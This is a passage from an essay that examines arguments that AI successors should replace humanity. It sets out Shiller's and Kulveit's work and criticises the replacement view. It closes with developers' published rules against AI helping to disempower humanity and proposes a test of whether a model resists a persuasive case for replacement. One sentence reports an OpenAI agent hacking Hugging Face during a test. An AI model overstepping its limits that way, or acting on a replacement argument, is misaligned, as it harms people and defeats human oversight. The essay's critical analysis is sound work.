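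Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. But if a guest's conclusion didn't follow, the models would tend to supply a premise that made it follow, even though the guest might have rejected that premise. So the 76 percent probably includes some arguments whose conclusions didn't follow, as well as arguments with a hidden premise.

Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic arguments about extinction with pessimistic ones and looked for the root disagreements. About 40 percent of these concerned causes, such as whether good AI systems could stop a rogue one. Another 26 percent concerned forecasts, 19 percent current facts, and only 11 percent values. An earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months reached a similar result.

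The dispute over replacement is less about causes and forecasts than about whether human extinction is unacceptable. Yann LeCun, who thinks the dangers of AI are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody will ever be able to guarantee control of a superintelligent AI, both treat it as unacceptable. People who agree on that tend to argue about how likely extinction is, but defenders of replacement don't accept that it would be unacceptable.

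The study's material on succession suggests that values matter more there. Koçak and colleagues grouped 36 arguments under the question of whether advanced AI is humanity's protector or its successor. Four guests presented it as good news that machines could hibernate, repair themselves and carry Earth's life and the human legacy into space even if biological humans died out. Two others presented it as bad news that machines could hibernate and repair themselves, arguing that the long-term future therefore belongs to machines and not to us. The two groups made nearly the same prediction but disagreed about whether it is good for something to carry on after humans are gone, which no forecast could settle.

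One guest thought that extinction caused by AI would be less bad than extinction caused by a biological disaster, because an AI would probably wipe humans out for some higher purpose, and interesting things would keep happening in the universe. His argument also depends on the premise that an interesting universe is worth having even if nobody in it finds it interesting.

The argument for replacement has its own unstated premise. Shiller says that the land, energy and materials that keep humans alive could be "more effectively spent" on artificial creatures. This assumes that whoever would get the most out of the Earth's resources should have them. People don't usually accept this premise when it is stated. A retired couple may get less out of a four-bedroom house than a family of seven would, but hardly anyone thinks the couple should therefore leave. A defender might reply that humanity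 has a weaker claim to the Earth than the couple has to their house. That may be right, but it needs an argument, and it is hard to ask for one while the premise is unstated.

### From a false conclusion to a false premise

Shiller allows readers to treat his paper as a reductio, and they can treat the whole argument for replacement the same way. Someone convinced that humanity should not give way to successors can infer that at least one step is false, even if they can't yet say which.

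Someone who is 99 percent sure that the conclusion is false can give the five premises at most a 1 percent chance of all being true. Their doubts about the individual premises must then total at least 99 percentage points, so their average confidence in each can't be higher than about 80 percent. The average can be that high only if the premises are almost never false together. If the premises are independent and equally likely, each can have a probability of only about 40 percent. So someone who finds the conclusion absurd can't consistently be nearly certain of every premise, but they don't have to find any single premise absurd.

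Sometimes it is obviously right to reason backward from a false conclusion to a mistake somewhere in the argument. The Greek philosopher Zeno argued that Achilles could never overtake a tortoise with a head start, because each time he reached the place where it had been, the tortoise would have moved a little farther. Mathematicians took about two thousand years to explain clearly what was wrong with this. People could reasonably reject Zeno's conclusion in the meantime, because they had seen fast runners overtake slow ones.

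Rejecting an argument because its conclusion seems absurd sometimes only protects a prejudice. In 1792, soon after Mary Wollstonecraft published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*, the philosopher Thomas Taylor parodied it in *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*. He suggested that if her arguments gave rights to women, similar ones would give rights to animals, which he treated as absurd, and he meant readers to infer that her arguments were bad. Taylor may have been right that the arguments were similar, but the idea that animals have rights looks quite reasonable today.

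People believe Achilles wins because they have watched races, whereas Taylor's conviction came mainly from what his society was used to. We have no comparable observations of replacement. Shiller remarks that reluctance to accept his conclusion is understandable "from creatures attached to their own existence", and he has a point, since humans stand to lose from replacement. But having something to lose doesn't make a person wrong. Enslaved people also had a strong interest in rejecting the arguments for slavery, and they judged those arguments much better than their owners did.

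How well the method works also depends on which conclusion people reject. Nearly everyone is sure that it would be wrong for successors to force eight billion people out of existence, and that conviction has survived a great deal of moral argument. This is a good reason to reject any set of premises that would permit it. But many people think it would be sad, though not wrong, for humanity to end gently because people stopped having children, so they have a much weaker reason to reject a premise that leads to that conclusion.

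### Replacing one group of people with another

We can test whether a conviction is mere prejudice in favor of humans by applying the same argument to two groups of humans. Suppose the people of the hills commit ten times as many murders as the people of the coast, and generations of teaching have changed this very little. The coast people are no less clever or musical. If the hill people gradually stopped having children and the coast people settled the hills, there would be less violence and more happiness, and no living person would lose much. The same five steps would then lead to the conclusion that the hill people should give way to the coast people.

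Almost everyone would reject this, including people with no particular attachment to the hills. Forcing the hill people to leave would obviously be monstrous, but even the voluntary version seems wrong. A hill couple who want a baby have good reason to raise the child to be gentle, but it's hard to see why the coast people's good behavior would give the couple any reason not to have the child.

A defender can reply that the example is unfair. Claims that some nation or race was violent by nature have been false, and people have often used them as an excuse for murder. So readers may be rejecting the fixity step without noticing, or recoiling from the history of such claims.

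A better test applies the argument to men, about whom the first premises are more plausible. Men make up about 90 percent of homicide suspects worldwide and are the more violent sex in every society measured. Women are gentler and can do everything else a civilization needs, so replacing men is feasible. With sperm banks and sex selection, couples could have only daughters, and within a century there would be hardly any men, without anyone having to die early. In 1982 the American feminist Sally Miller Gearhart proposed something similar, a nonviolent reduction of men to about a tenth of the population.

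Most people who hear this proposal to stop having sons reject it. They point out that the great majority of men never kill anyone, that women love their sons and husbands, and that there are other ways to reduce violence. These are good replies, and people can also use all of them to defend humanity. If they succeed for men, a defender of replacement has to explain why they fail for humanity as a whole.

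The most natural explanation is that the gap is much bigger. Women are only somewhat gentler than men, whereas successors might live lives a thousand times as good as any human life. This difference is real, and the test can't rule out that it matters. But the defender is now relying on how good the successors' lives would be rather than on how badly humans behave. A defender could also accept the conclusion in every case and say that hill people and men would do a good thing by letting themselves be replaced. That is consistent, but very few people drawn to the argument from human harm would want to say it.

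The replies should face the same test. It is too strong to defend humanity by claiming that every group may do whatever it takes to keep its place in the world. The hill people could then drive out coast families who moved in next door, and racists who fear that immigrants will outnumber them would have a point. A more modest defense passes the test. It would allow the members of any group to go on having children, but not to stop others from doing the same. This would protect humans against pressure to disappear, though it wouldn't entitle them to the whole planet if successors already lived there.

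### Why the idea spreads

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* explains why intelligent people accept the argument despite its many weak points, largely setting aside whether the view is true. Kulveit starts from the premise that people find it uncomfortable to hold conflicting beliefs, and that ideas which relieve this discomfort tend to spread.

People who build AI often face such a clash. Most know the arguments that AI could end in disaster and are making it more powerful anyway, yet nearly everyone wants to see themselves as a hero. It is also sad to think that machines will make one's talents obsolete, and frightening to think about extinction. And centuries of experience have taught people that technology usually makes life better. Kulveit predicts that people under this strain will look for a story in which their work is heroic, history is on their side and the future will be good.

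The belief that AI should replace humanity lets people see building worthy successors as noble and human extinction as no longer a tragedy. Kulveit thinks people assemble this belief from existing ideas and attitudes, such as guilt about the environment, the fight against racism and the idea that machines are our children. Contempt for humanity also makes the loss seem smaller. Kulveit quotes Faggella's remark that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth. On this account, the argument's claim about human harm can appeal even to people who have never worried much about the suffering of animals such as chickens.

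Kulveit admits that other ways to relieve the strain are more popular, such as deciding that the risk is low or that it's better for the good guys to get there first. He also suggests that chatbots now help spread the idea. Users tend to protect and promote chatbots that claim to be conscious, and these chatbots often talk about partnership between humans and AI or about cosmic evolution.

This seems plausible for some people in the industry, but it can't explain where the idea came from. Moravec was predicting mind children in the 1980s, when robots could barely cross a room. Dietrich and Shiller are philosophers who weren't racing to build a dangerous machine. Even within AI companies, the belief might come before the job, since people who already think machine minds would be wonderful are presumably more likely to take a job building them. A survey could test this by asking people about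 replacement before they join an AI company and again a few years later.

A more basic objection is that where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it's true. The chemist August Kekulé said that the structure of benzene came to him when he dozed by the fire and saw a snake seize its own tail, and benzene is in fact a ring. People who fear AI may also have a comforting motive, since they may enjoy feeling that they have seen a danger everyone else has missed. People who reject replacement have the most obvious motive. If a comforting motive were enough to refute a belief, all of these views would be refuted.

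If, as Kulveit suggests, people at AI companies would find replacement appealing whether or not the arguments for it were any good, then the fact that many of them accept it is not much evidence that it's right. Kulveit adds that philosophy can produce plausible arguments for almost any conclusion and that most people can't tell the good ones from the bad, so motives have more influence on what they believe. But whether Shiller's argument is sound doesn't depend on who finds it comforting, and the only way to answer it is to find the faulty step.

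### What AI developers tell their models

A persuasive argument for ending humanity would be more dangerous if a powerful AI accepted it. Anthropic's published document on how its Claude models should think and behave addresses such arguments directly. Most of its guidance is for Claude to weigh costs and benefits, but it also lists a few "hard constraints" that no instruction or argument can override. One is that Claude should never help with an attempt to kill or disempower the vast majority of humanity.

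Anthropic lets Claude say that an argument is interesting and that it can't immediately answer it, as long as Claude still refuses to act on it. Anthropic also says that a persuasive case for crossing one of these lines should make Claude more suspicious that "something questionable is going on".

Simple arithmetic supports growing more suspicious as an argument for ending humanity gets better. Suppose that only one in 1,000 such arguments is sound, and that an AI recognizes every sound argument and is fooled by just 1 percent of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 arguments, it will accept about 11, and ten of those will be unsound. If the AI acted on whatever convinced it, it would be making a catastrophic mistake about nine times out of ten, even though it was an excellent judge of arguments.

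Anthropic accepts that following a fixed rule may sometimes be a mistake, but thinks the reliability is worth it. The rule limits only Claude's own actions and doesn't require Claude to use any means available to stop others from ending humanity, so Claude can always comply by refusing. The rule also avoids the main danger of running an argument backward, which is that people stop thinking about a conclusion they dislike. Claude can keep discussing the argument, and might even come to think it's a good one, but isn't free to act on it.

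OpenAI has taken a somewhat different approach. *our approach to the model spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously." Models should follow OpenAI's published rules and the instructions of developers and users. This blocks one route to replacement, because an AI pursuing the good on its own initiative might conclude that the good requires replacing humans. In October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gave models more room to use their own judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, but they must remain faithful to human intentions and accept human oversight.

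AI models may not behave as their developers' published principles describe. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI concedes its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated guidelines, and that one of its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published a test of whether its models resist a long and clever case for replacing humanity. Such a test wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could give a model the argument one plausible step at a time, then offer it a chance to act on the conclusion in a simulation.

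Anthropic's rule is also meant to settle only cases where Claude knows, or thinks it quite likely, that an action would kill or disempower most people. Gentle replacement might never look like such a case. If Claude helped a campaign persuade a billion couples to have artificial children, it wouldn't be killing anyone, and each couple could still refuse. Anthropic's separate rule against manipulation would forbid Claude to frighten or trick them, but Claude would largely have to use its own judgment about whether to help with an honest campaign.
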